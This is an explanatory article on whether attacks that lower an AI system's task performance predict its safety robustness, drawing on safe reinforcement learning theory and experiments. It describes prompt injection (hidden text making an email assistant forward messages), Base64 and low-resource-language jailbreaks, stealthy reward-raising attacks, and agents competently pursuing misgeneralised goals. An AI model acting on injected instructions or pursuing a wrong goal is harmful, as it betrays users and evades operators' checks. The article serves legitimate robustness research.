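# What attacks that degrade an AI system's capability reveal about its safety robustness

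## Two kinds of attack and two kinds of failure

An adversarial attack manipulates what an AI system reads, senses or learns from in order to make it behave in ways its developers did not intend. Researchers have built such attacks against image classifiers, game-playing programs, robots and chatbots. They use them largely to measure robustness, which is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone interferes with it.

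What such a test measures depends on the attacker's goal. A capability attack, such as those that make superhuman Go programs lose, aims to lower the system's success at its task. Depending on the field, it is also called an untargeted, reward-minimising or denial-of-service attack. A safety attack aims to produce forbidden or harmful behaviour, whether or not task success falls. Capability robustness is how well task success holds up under attack, and safety robustness is how well the limits on harmful behaviour hold up. Someone who runs only capability attacks measures capability robustness directly but has to infer safety robustness, and that inference may not be sound.

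### A driverless car under both attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) illustrates adversarial attacks by describing how misleading road markings could send a driverless car into oncoming traffic. Such markings are an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misreads it.

Suppose the car's driving software is a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing at the task. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions. In safe reinforcement learning, the developers add a second number, the cost, which scores violations of a safety limit. They look for a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the cost low. In this example, the car earns one point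 of reward for every 100 metres of progress on a two-kilometre route and one unit of cost for every second it spends in the oncoming lane.

Now an attacker can shift each of the car's sensor readings by at most a small amount ε, called the perturbation budget. An attacker who wants to keep the car from finishing its route looks for shifts that make a clear road look blocked. The car stops after 200 metres, earning 2 points of reward instead of 20 and incurring no cost. A second attacker, with the same access, ε and search algorithm, looks for shifts that displace the car's estimate of where its lane is. The car finishes the route and collects all 20 points, but spends 15 seconds driving toward oncoming traffic. A test that recorded only reward would show the braking attack as a serious vulnerability and miss the lane attack.

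A policy can even earn more reward by breaking the safety limit. If the car's own lane is congested, driving in the oncoming lane is a faster way to the destination. Safe reinforcement learning researchers call a policy that does this a tempting policy.

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, write the two aims as two optimisation problems. Let ξ stand for the attacker's strategy, τ for everything that happens in one run of the agent under attack, and R(τ) for the total reward the agent collects in that run. An attacker who wants the agent to do badly solves

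$$\xi^* = \arg\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

which means choosing the strategy that makes the agent's expected reward as small as possible. An attacker with a specific outcome in mind writes a separate score, R_ξ, that is high when the outcome occurs, and solves

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\xi}(\tau)\right]$$

The survey's example of such an outcome is a vehicle crash. Setting R_ξ to −R turns the targeted problem into the reward-minimising one, so a capability attack is a special case of a targeted attack. Setting R_ξ to the cost gives the lane attack. The attacker's objective then no longer includes the agent's own reward, so it neither rewards nor penalises task success. "Targeted" is broader than "safety attack", since an attacker could target something harmless, such as making the car take a scenic route.

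The same methods work for both aims with very little change. In the simplest gradient attack that Schott and colleagues describe, the attacker computes how a loss (a measure of error) changes with each input value and then adjusts the input accordingly. The loss compares the model's output with a label. The attacker can use the correct answer as the label and push the model away from it, or choose a different decision and push the model towards that.

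Their survey also shows how easily safety is left out. It defines robust training as finding the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst disturbance in a permitted set. That definition has no cost term, and the survey treats methods that constrain cost as a separate family. It also says that the general goal of any adversarial attack is to reduce the agent's performance. This is true of the lane attack only if "performance" includes staying in lane, which the reward in this example did not include.

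### Attacks on language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have their own versions of these attacks and failures. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on example answers and human ratings. This includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a browser or an email account, are also open to prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, to make it act for the attacker. This works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart.

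Papers on these attacks often report two measurements. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the stated goal. Utility under attack is the share of the user's tasks that the agent still completes correctly during an attack. Readers need to know the attacker's goal to interpret a success rate, because 60% could be how often a model gave wrong answers to arithmetic problems or how often it sent private files to a stranger.

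How hard the attacker tried also matters. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular model or defence under test. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) urge researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, because new defences often look very strong and then quickly fail against unforeseen attacks. A low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence of either kind of robustness.

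### How NIST sorts attacks by goal

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along several dimensions, including when in the system's life the attack happens, the attacker's access and knowledge, and the attacker's goal. This section focuses on the goal. The taxonomy lists three goals for attacks on predictive systems, such as classifiers, and adds a fourth, misuse enablement, for generative systems.

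| Attacker's goal in the NIST taxonomy | What the attacker tries to do | Example | Closest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Disrupt other users' timely and reliable access to the system | Hidden text tells a chatbot that it may not use its search tool | Capability attack |
| Integrity violation | Make the system misperform and produce what the attacker wants | Hidden text makes an agent carry out the attacker's task | Either, depending on the output |
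| Privacy compromise | Obtain restricted information | Hidden text makes an email assistant forward messages to the attacker | Safety attack |
| Misuse enablement | Get round the owner's restrictions on the system's use | A jailbreak draws out an answer that the model would normally refuse | Safety attack |

The last column is an imperfect translation, and the integrity row fits worst. Integrity violations include both an altered image that only lowers a classifier's accuracy and an agent that an attacker has hijacked. A reader therefore cannot tell from the term "integrity violation" alone which kind of robustness a study measured.

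Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy lists some attack classes under more than one goal because the same technique can serve different ends. Prompt injection is the clearest example. A few sentences on a web page can give a model a long, pointless job to do before it answers, or tell it to begin each sentence with a marker that ends its output, so that the user gets an empty reply. With control of the same page and about the same amount of text, an attacker can instead make the model recommend a fraudulent product. Vassilev and colleagues also note that a hijacked agent may perform the attacker's task in addition to the user's, so an attack can succeed even when the user's task gets done.

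### Capability and goals in alignment research

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, made a similar distinction while thinking mostly about accidents. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a trained system that has come to pursue an objective of its own and then meets situations unlike those in its training. The system may break down, or it may go on competently pursuing an objective that matched the developers' during training but no longer does. It scores badly on what the developers wanted in both cases, so a single robustness score cannot distinguish them.

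Mikulik proposed two axes of robustness instead, one for capabilities and one for alignment. On this view, more robustness is not always better, because robust capabilities help only if the system's objective is robustly the right one. He suggested that people might prefer some systems to become totally confused in a new situation rather than competently pursue the wrong goal. He admitted that there was not yet an obvious way to measure either axis.

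In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still skilfully reached the end of the level but often ignored the coin. They called this goal misgeneralisation and distinguished it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

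Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal test. An agent's behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of the observed behaviour under a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward, and p_dev(τ) is its probability under a mixture of policies that optimise nothing. In plainer terms, the agent is failing, but its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of an aimless mechanism. They suggest that this may be the more dangerous way to fail, since a capable agent with a wrong goal can steer into arbitrarily bad states, while incompetence brings only accidents. (With cars, accidents are bad enough.)

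An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is even closer to the driverless car, because the same agent fails in both ways. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, it learned to follow an expert partner that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they left its view alone and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it expertly past every obstacle, and kept following even though it could see the penalties as they arrived. It ended up with a large negative reward, whereas an agent that does nothing or acts at random usually gets 0 or 1.

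*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of which outcomes are good. Repairs that improve the world model should make the agent less likely to blunder in new situations, but if its model of good outcomes is systematically off, they also let it plan more competently towards the wrong outcomes.

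Not everyone accepts that capability failures can be separated from failures of objective. In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked for an example of the first that was not also the second. When someone suggested an image classifier fooled by an adversarial example, the reader replied that if the objective is "classify pandas accurately", that looks like a failure of objective too. Another commenter gave the example of robots that plan by search and do badly in new settings because the search is too hard for them, even though the reward they are trying to maximise has not changed. He conceded that an observer who assumed the robot was planning perfectly would infer a different and stranger reward from its behaviour. But he defended the distinction on practical grounds, arguing that people tell incompetence from bad aims all the time, and that researchers can often do so by fine-tuning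 or prompting a model to see whether it already had the missing skill. Langosco and colleagues also consider the two hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. They find the separation more tractable in reinforcement learning, where capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works and the goal to understanding the reward.

These experiments show that the same agent can fail in either way, depending on the disturbance, but they do not settle the question about attacks. The researchers changed the environments without searching for the most damaging change within a budget. Also, following the wrong partner around some spheres shows a mistaken goal but is hardly a harmful act, so alignment robustness is only closely related to safety robustness. Finally, the experiments do not show whether agents that cope well with an upside-down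 view also tend to cope well with a bad partner, which we would need to know to infer safety robustness from capability attacks.

The same pattern occurs under deliberate attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe a family of jailbreaks that exploit "mismatched generalization". The attacker encodes a harmful request in Base64 (a standard way of writing data as plain characters) or translates it into a less common language. The model learned to understand such text in its general training but may have seen little of it in its safety training, so it complies. The attack requires the model to understand the disguised request, so a model that could not read Base64 would be immune to the Base64 version.

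### Where taxonomies put degraded performance

Benchmark builders disagree about whether a drop in performance is a safety matter. *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment* (Khanna, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents 9,000 attack prompts in three classes: jailbreaks, attacks on the controllability of a model's output, and performance degradation. It treats all three as failures of alignment and calls the last a "functional" one. Performance degradation accounts for 3,300 of the prompts, more than a third. An attack success rate pooled over all the prompts would mix wrong or inconsistent answers with dangerous ones, so a model could improve its score considerably by becoming more accurate without becoming any harder to misuse.

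By contrast, *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews robustness and safety under two of six separate headings, alongside hallucination, privacy, fairness and authentication. TrustLLM, a benchmark that Vassilev and colleagues list, also scores the two separately. Separate headings let readers check whether the scores rise and fall together, but a heading called "robustness" may still include tests in which the attacker wanted something harmful. The reliable way to classify a test is by what it counted as a success for the attacker.

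### Three possible answers

A system's robustness to capability attacks might predict its robustness to safety attacks, because both kinds of attack exploit the sensitivity of neural networks to small changes in their input. A policy whose actions change sharply when its sensor readings shift slightly is vulnerable to both. If this shared weakness causes most failures of both kinds, capability tests, which are easier to run, could stand in for safety tests.

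Attacks that degrade an AI system's capability might reveal nothing about its safety robustness. A model's skill at arithmetic and its habit of refusing dangerous requests come from different stages of training, and an attacker may be able to disrupt one without affecting the other. In that case, a system's score on a test of one would not help predict its score on a test of the other.

Results from capability attacks might instead mislead us about safety. An agent that stays competent under pressure may also carry out an attacker's instructions most competently, while a weak agent looks safe because it fails at the harmful task along with everything else. In that case, choosing the system with the best capability robustness could mean choosing the more dangerous one.

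## What theory says about inferring one kind of robustness from the other

Theory can show when one kind of robustness limits the other, though it cannot settle how often the two go together in practice. Suppose an attacker can shift each observation by at most ε before it reaches a policy that has finished training. Each rule the attacker might use for shifting observations produces a behaviour with some average reward and some average cost. Every such behaviour can be plotted as a point, with reward on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical. A capability attack that minimises reward searches for the leftmost point, while a safety attack that maximises cost searches for the highest. A tester who has found the leftmost point knows that all the others lie to its right, but not how high they go.

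*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the attacker, whatever its goal, as a second decision-maker for whom the victim agent is part of the environment. Finding the best attack is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar construction to prove that a strongest reward-maximising attacker and a strongest cost-maximising attacker always exist, and that neither gains anything by acting randomly.

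### A delivery robot with three behaviours

Suppose a delivery robot normally takes a safe route, and its developers limit its cost to 1 per trip. An attacker with a given budget can make the robot do any of three things.

| Behaviour | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe route | 8 | 0 |
| Cut through a crowd | 10 | 5 |
| Stall | 0 | 0 |

A reward-minimising attacker makes the robot stall. The parcel is late but nobody is harmed, so the tester records a total loss of reward and no cost. A reward-maximising attacker sends the robot through the crowd, which raises its reward to 10 and its cost to five times the limit. A cost-maximising attacker does the same. If cutting through the crowd had a cost of 500 instead of 5, the capability test would give the same result.

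The test can also rank two robots in the wrong order. Suppose attackers can make robot A stall but cannot get it into the crowd, while the reverse is true of robot B. Under the capability attack, robot A's reward falls to 0, while robot B's never drops below 8, a perfect score for capability robustness. Robot B ranks higher, although it is the only one attackers can make dangerous.

If crashing replaces stalling in the example, with a reward of −5 and a cost of 20, the reward-minimising attacker makes the robot crash, and the capability test finds the worst hazard. The reward-maximising attacker still chooses the crowd and misses this hazard. The reward-minimising attacker has the same objective and budget as before, and the only difference is that the least rewarding behaviour it can cause is now dangerous instead of harmless. A second test could still mislead the developers. If they fixed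 the robot so that no attack within the budget could make it crash, its lowest reward would return to 8, but the route through the crowd would still be open.

### Why a more rewarding policy must be unsafe

Liu and colleagues set out the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step and a cost for each step, which lies between 0 and a maximum C_m. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less: whatever happens t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t. Write V_r(π) and V_c(π) for the expected discounted reward and cost of a policy π. The task is then

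$$\max_{\pi}\ V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le\kappa$$

where κ is the cost limit. Let π* be the best policy that respects the limit. The tempting policies, such as driving in the oncoming lane to beat congestion, are those that earn more reward than π*.

Their Lemma 1 is that every tempting policy breaks the limit. If one respected the limit, it would be a permitted policy with more reward than the best permitted policy, which is a contradiction. But not every policy that breaks the limit is tempting. Crashing, for example, earns too little reward, so an attacker who looks only for tempting behaviour will miss some of the dangers.

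Lemma 2 concerns where the best policy sits. In a problem that has tempting policies, the expected cost of π* is exactly κ, with nothing to spare. To see why, suppose that π* cost less than κ, and let π′ be a tempting policy. The developers could then build a third policy that tosses a weighted coin before each trip and follows π′ with probability

$$\alpha=\frac{\kappa-V_c(\pi^*)}{V_c(\pi')-V_c(\pi^*)}$$

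and π* the rest of the time. The average cost of this mixture is exactly κ, and it earns more than π* did, so π* was not the best policy after all. For the delivery robot, α is (1 − 0)/(5 − 0), or 0.2. Cutting through the crowd on one trip in five gives an average reward of 8.4 and an average cost of 1. That beats the safe route's 8 and still meets the limit on paper. An attacker then needs to change very little. Raising the share of trips through the crowd from 20% to 21% takes the average cost to 1.05.

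The lemma holds for averages over many trips, not for each trip. Its proof needs policies that can toss the coin, though Liu and colleagues expect ordinary policies to reach the boundary in most environments. In practice, training tends to stop short of the boundary. The standard policies they trained had average costs between 0 and 4.55 before any attack, against a limit of 5.

Liu and colleagues call an attack effective if it raises cost and stealthy if it does not lower reward. They prove in Proposition 1 that a reward-maximising attack on π* is both, provided the attacker's budget is large enough to raise the reward above that of π*. The attacked policy is then tempting by definition, so by Lemma 1 it breaks the cost limit. This seems odd at first, because the attacker is pursuing the same reward that the developers trained the agent to pursue.

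Liu and colleagues argue that such an attack is stealthy because operators usually set an alarm for poor performance. A car that arrives early may not look faulty, as a late one would. Safety signals are also often sparse, and a collision sensor may register nothing until the collision. They acknowledge a stricter definition of stealth, under which a rise in reward would also count as suspicious. An operator using it might well notice a robot whose average reward had jumped from 8.4 to 10.

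In this proposition, a "large enough" budget ε is one that lets the attack raise the reward, and no one could calculate that value beforehand. If no permitted shift raises the reward, the proposition does not apply. The starting policy also has to be optimal. Suppose an over-cautious robot takes a long route worth 6. An attacker who maximises the robot's reward might only push it onto the safe route worth 8, which would leave nobody worse off. The proposition also does not give the size of the violation, which could be slight.

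Liu and colleagues also work out what a tester can conclude when a policy passes. A policy that stays within the cost limit under the strongest cost-maximising attacker will stay within it under every attacker with the same budget. If it stays within the limit under the strongest reward-maximising attacker, the tester can conclude only that no attacker with that budget can make it tempting, and it might still crash. Passing a reward-minimising test supports neither conclusion. These conclusions hold only if the tester has found the strongest attacker, and practical attacks can miss it because they follow gradients through learned estimates of reward and cost.

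Liu and colleagues leave out problems with no tempting policies, because an agent that maximises reward is safe in them. But the capability test can still be uninformative about safety in these problems. If the reward for going through the crowd is 7 instead of 10, the safe route has the highest reward of the three original behaviours, so no policy is tempting. The reward-minimising attacker still makes the robot stall, and the tester still learns nothing about the crowd.

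### Two worst cases that do not merge

Researchers who try to build policies that are both robust and safe run into the same difficulty. A standard method in safe reinforcement learning replaces the limit on cost with a penalty, subtracting λ times the cost from the reward and maximising the combined score. Without an attacker, and under mild conditions, a well-chosen λ gives the same optimum as the original problem, a property called strong duality. It would be convenient if a single attacker could then target the combined score.

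*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) explains why inferring one kind of robustness from the other can fail. Its adversary acts in the world alongside the agent, like a driver who refuses to let an autonomous car merge. The adversary that reduces reward the most need not be the one that causes the worst violation of the safety constraint, so the worst case for each requires a separate search.

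The original delivery robot shows the effect. With λ = 1, the combined scores are 8 for the safe route, 5 for the crowd and 0 for stalling, so the attacker makes the robot stall. The crowd gets the lowest score only when λ is above 2. No single attack achieves both the worst reward (0) and the worst cost (5), because they belong to different behaviours. Ganguly and colleagues respond by penalising only violations of the limit, but heavily. Under their rule the crowd would score 10 − 4λ, so the attacker would send the robot there for any λ above 2.5.

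In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already proved that strong duality can fail when the policy must withstand the worst case for reward and for each constraint. Their counterexample has two states, two actions and one uncertain transition probability. They add that penalty methods may still reach the right answer in some problems. Both papers study changes in how the environment responds to actions, whereas Liu and colleagues study false observations. But both settings involve two separate worst-case problems over the same set of disturbances, and the solution to one need not solve the other.

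*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines separate adversaries for performance and safety. It judges safety by the worst moment of a run instead of by total cost. This leads to the robust invariant set, the states from which some policy can keep the system safe whatever the adversary does. Outside that set, a system may be breaking no rule at present, but no policy can guarantee that it will stay safe. For example, a car that has not hit anything may no longer be able to stop in time if the road turns out to be slippery. Searching for low reward does not locate the edge of this set. *TCRL* (2026) likewise gives worst-case cost its own equation and trains a separate network to estimate it.

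### What the two kinds of robustness share

The two kinds of robustness are still connected, because an attacker who alters the agent's observations can reduce its capability or safety only by changing its actions.

Theorists measure the change in actions by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. A policy has smoothness constant L if shifting an observation by a distance d changes its action distribution by at most L × d in total variation distance. A smaller L means a smoother policy, and an attacker with budget ε can change the action distribution by at most L × ε at each step.

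Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, used this distance to limit the loss of reward. If R_max is the largest reward, in absolute size, that a single step can bring, and D is the largest change in action probabilities that the attacker can cause, then from any starting state

$$\text{loss of reward}\ \le\ 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,D$$

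Theorem 3 of Liu and colleagues is the counterpart for cost. For a policy π that respects the limit when nobody is attacking it, the cost under any attack ν within the budget satisfies

$$V_c(\pi\circ\nu)-\kappa\ \le\ \frac{2C_mD}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{4\gamma D}{1-\gamma}\right)\left(p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here D is set to its upper limit, Lε. The policy acting on the observations the attacker supplies is π∘ν, and p_s is the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step.

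Suppose the budget is 0.05, the discount factor is 0.9, the maximum reward and maximum cost per step are both 1, and p_s = 0.1. If L = 0.1, Theorem 3 adds 0.1 × 1.18 × 9.1, or about 1.07, to the cost limit. If L = 1, it adds 1 × 2.8 × 9.1, or about 25.5.

| Guarantee | L = 0.1 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in action probabilities | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Largest loss of reward (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.91 | 9.1 |
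| Largest cost above the limit (Liu and colleagues) | 1.07 | 25.5 |

The last figure, 25.5, rules nothing out as a bound on how far the cost can exceed the limit, because an agent that incurred the maximum cost at every step would have a total discounted cost of only 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The reward guarantee for L = 1 is hardly better if rewards lie between 0 and 1, since the agent could then lose at most 10. For L = 0.1, both guarantees rule out some outcomes.

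The bound is much looser over longer horizons. Liu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.995 in their experiments, which would make the maximum discounted cost in this example 200. With L = 0.1 and everything else unchanged, the theorem would allow a cost about 1,983 above the limit. The bound would rule something out only if L were below roughly 0.025. Liu and colleagues describe the bound as tight because it shrinks to κ when ε or L goes to zero. That is correct at zero, but it doesn't show that the bound is close to the true cost for the policies people actually train.

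The bound also depends little on how far the agent stays from danger. Liu and colleagues sensibly read the p_s term as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states, but in the example with L = 0.1, increasing p_s from 0.1 to 1 only raises the bound from 1.07 to 1.18. The rest of the bound comes from a worst-case assumption about the cost of all later steps.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to teams in which an attacker falsifies the observations of m agents. The leading part of their bound grows with m²ε, so doubling the number of compromised agents quadruples it, while doubling the budget ε only doubles it. They suggest that compromising more agents may therefore do more damage. An upper bound alone cannot establish this, because it doesn't show that an attacker can reach the limit, and in their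 own tests a larger ε did not always do more harm. Their formula also has a 2 where Liu and colleagues' has a 4, which would lower the 25.5 in the example to 17.3, still a vacuous bound.

These theorems show that a smooth enough policy can lose only a little reward and incur only a little extra cost under attack. But a policy that loses little reward under attack may not be smooth at all. For example, an attacker can switch Robot B completely from the safe route to the crowd, the largest possible change in its actions, and its reward never falls below 8. A tester therefore can't use a good reward score to infer that a policy is smooth and, from that, that it is safe.

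Smoothness doesn't guarantee good behaviour to begin with, either. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which an attacker reduces the normally optimal policy's reward to zero, while a random policy still earns some. The random policy ignores its observations, so L is zero and falsifying them has no effect, but it would be a terrible policy in a crowded street. Theorem 3 avoids this problem only by assuming a policy that already respects the limit.

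### When the inference is valid

A capability test can support a conclusion about safety if reward and cost fail together. More exactly, every behaviour within the attacker's reach that has a high cost must also have a low reward, and the tester must know roughly how much reward goes with how much cost. Suppose the delivery robot can only take the safe route (8, 0) or crash (−5, 20), or do some mixture of the two. Each unit of cost then takes 13/20 of a point off the reward, which gives

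$$\text{cost}=\tfrac{20}{13}\,(8-\text{reward})$$

If the strongest reward-minimising attacker can lower the average reward only to 7.35, the average cost cannot exceed 1, so the robot stays within its limit. An average reward of 6.7 would mean crashing on one trip in ten, for an average cost of 2.

This calculation fails if the crowd is among the attacker's options, because the robot can then incur a cost of 5 without losing any reward. The inference therefore works only if the worst capability failure is dangerous and no dangerous behaviour leaves the reward intact. A tester cannot establish the second condition from rewards alone. Any problem with tempting policies has dangerous behaviours that leave the reward intact, by definition, so the inference can hold there only if the attacker's budget is too small to reach them, and someone would have to check that separately.

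The other valid route is to measure smoothness itself, and some work on reward robustness comes close. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) bases its reward guarantee on an assumed value of L, and *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) defines, for each state, the largest change in action probabilities that a permitted shift can cause. A proven upper limit on that change would carry over to cost through an argument like that of Liu and colleagues, because the quantity involves neither reward nor cost. The largest change found by a particular attack would not be enough, since a better attack might find a larger one, and neither would the reward that remains after the attack.

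This standard is hard to meet. Total variation is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues bound it using another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a policy draws a single action value from a bell curve of fixed width. In the L = 0.1 example, this method can guarantee a change of at most 0.005 only if no permitted shift moves the centre of the curve by more than 1% of its standard deviation. A policy with no randomness does even worse, because total variation counts even a tiny change in its chosen action as the maximum change of 1. The bound is then no help, and the tester has to search for high cost directly.

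## Attacking the same reinforcement learning agent in both ways

Liu and colleagues tested their theory by training simulated robots to do a task safely, then attacking the same robots in several ways and recording both task reward and safety violations. Researchers have since made similar comparisons on other agents, teams of agents and one physical robot. In most of these experiments, the attack that most reduced task performance did little harm to safety. The main exceptions were a simulated drone and the physical robot.

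### Three robots, two tasks and five attackers

Liu and colleagues used a car, a drone and a walking robot called an ant. In the Run task, a robot earns reward by moving quickly along a corridor and incurs cost at each step outside the corridor or over a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward by moving quickly around a circle and incurs cost at each step outside a strip that is narrower than the circle. Following the whole circle earns more reward but takes the robot outside the strip on both sides.

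They trained each robot with PPO-Lagrangian, a common safe reinforcement learning method that adjusts the penalty on cost during training. The cost limit was 5 per run, and runs lasted 100 to 300 steps. They trained every agent five times from different random starting points and tested each one for 50 runs under each attacker. The policies were small neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 or 256 units.

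Every attacker could shift each value in an observation by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant.

| Attacker | What the attacker tries to cause |
|---|---|
| Random | Nothing in particular (the shifts are random noise) |
| Maximum action difference (MAD) | The largest change in the robot's action probabilities |
| Adaptive MAD (AMAD) | The same, but only in states where the expected future cost is high |
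| Maximum cost | The highest expected future cost |
| Maximum reward | The highest expected future reward |

MAD is the capability attack in this set. Zhang and colleagues designed it to lower the reward of ordinary reinforcement learning agents, although its objective includes neither reward nor cost. AMAD is a hybrid that uses an estimate of danger to choose when to attack and MAD to choose how. With Liu and colleagues' settings, it attacks in only about the riskiest tenth of states.

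The attackers had equal budgets, but the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attackers took up to 200 search steps for each observation, while MAD took 60. Part of any gap between their results could therefore come from the number of search steps rather than from their different objectives.

### Low reward, little danger

Each cell below gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Robot and task | No attack | Random | MAD | AMAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
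|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 553 / 16.7 | 501 / 0.0 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184.0 | 625 / 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0.0 | 347 / 20.5 | 351 / 48.3 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79.0 | 359 / 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 700 / 2.2 | 692 / 7.1 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 65.6 | 714 / 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 404 / 29.6 | 181 / 4.9 | 407 / 21.9 | 248 / 38.6 | 296 / 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 659 / 14.3 | 265 / 42.0 | 635 / 29.0 | 153 / 24.1 | 122 / 20.0 |
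| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 184 / 4.9 | 178 / 4.9 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67.4 | 232 / 80.6 |

Car-Run gives the clearest result. The maximum-reward attacker raised the car's cost from 0.16 to 184 in runs of 200 steps, while its reward rose from 561 to 625. MAD cut the reward to 501 and the cost to 0.04. AMAD raised the cost to 3.7, still within the limit. Random noise harmed safety more than MAD or AMAD did.

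Much of this is because reward in Run mostly measures speed. An attack that slows the car down lowers its reward but also takes it further below the speed limit, while one that makes it drive faster raises its reward and pushes it over the limit.

The thousandfold rise in cost, to 184, overstates how much more dangerous the car became. The cost goes up by one for each step over the limit, however large the excess. The reward rose by only 11%, which suggests that the car drove slightly too fast for nearly the whole run.

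Liu and colleagues suggest that MAD has a weak effect on safety because an agent that is losing reward may also stay away from high-risk regions. The Car-Circle results fit this explanation. MAD cut the car's reward by 59% but raised its cost only to 4.9, while random noise cut the reward by less than 10% and raised the cost to 29.6. Liu and colleagues also found that the agent's cost generally rose with the attacker's budget for every attacker except MAD.

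Directly minimising reward is a purer capability attack than MAD, and Liu and colleagues tried it on four of the six tasks. It cut reward by about 12% on Car-Run, 24% on Drone-Run, 27% on Ant-Run and 57% on Ant-Circle. It did not raise the average cost on any of the four, and the highest average cost under this attack was 1.2. They did not report results of this attack for Car-Circle or Drone-Circle, the two tasks on which MAD had cut reward most.

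The same test helps to interpret an odd result on Drone-Run, where MAD raised the cost to 48.3 without lowering the reward. MAD changed the drone's behaviour in a way that happened to be unsafe but still well rewarded. The attack that did make the drone worse at its task left its cost at zero, so the MAD result does not seem to be a case of a capability attack exposing a safety problem.

A developer who ranked these six agents by their reward under MAD would be badly misled about their safety. The drone on Run, the ant on Run and the ant on Circle would look the most robust, because they lost 5% of their reward or less. But the maximum-reward attacker raised their costs to between 79 and 121, at least 15 times the limit.

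### Why the circling drone is different

On Drone-Circle, the capability attack did the most damage to safety. MAD raised the cost to 42.0 and AMAD to 29.0, while the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attackers raised it to only 24.1 and 20.0. Those two also hurt task performance, cutting reward by 78% and 83%. The standard deviations of the costs across runs were between 18 and 37, so the exact order of the attackers is uncertain. Still, a tester who had tried only the two attacks designed for safe reinforcement learning would have underestimated how much an attack could raise the cost.

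MAD's effect on cost seems to depend more on the robot's body than on its safety margin. MAD caused costs above 40 on both drone tasks and no higher than 7.1 on the other four. The drone was close to the cost limit even without an attack, but the ant on Circle had almost the same margin, and MAD barely changed its cost. A car or an ant that acts on bad information can slow down or wander inside the safe region, but a drone has to keep balancing, so a large wrong action is probably more likely to carry it out of bounds.

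On the Circle task, reward and cost get worse together. The reward depends on staying close to the circle, so a drone that an attacker throws off course loses reward as it leaves the strip. On Run, however, a drone can break the limit and still make good progress.

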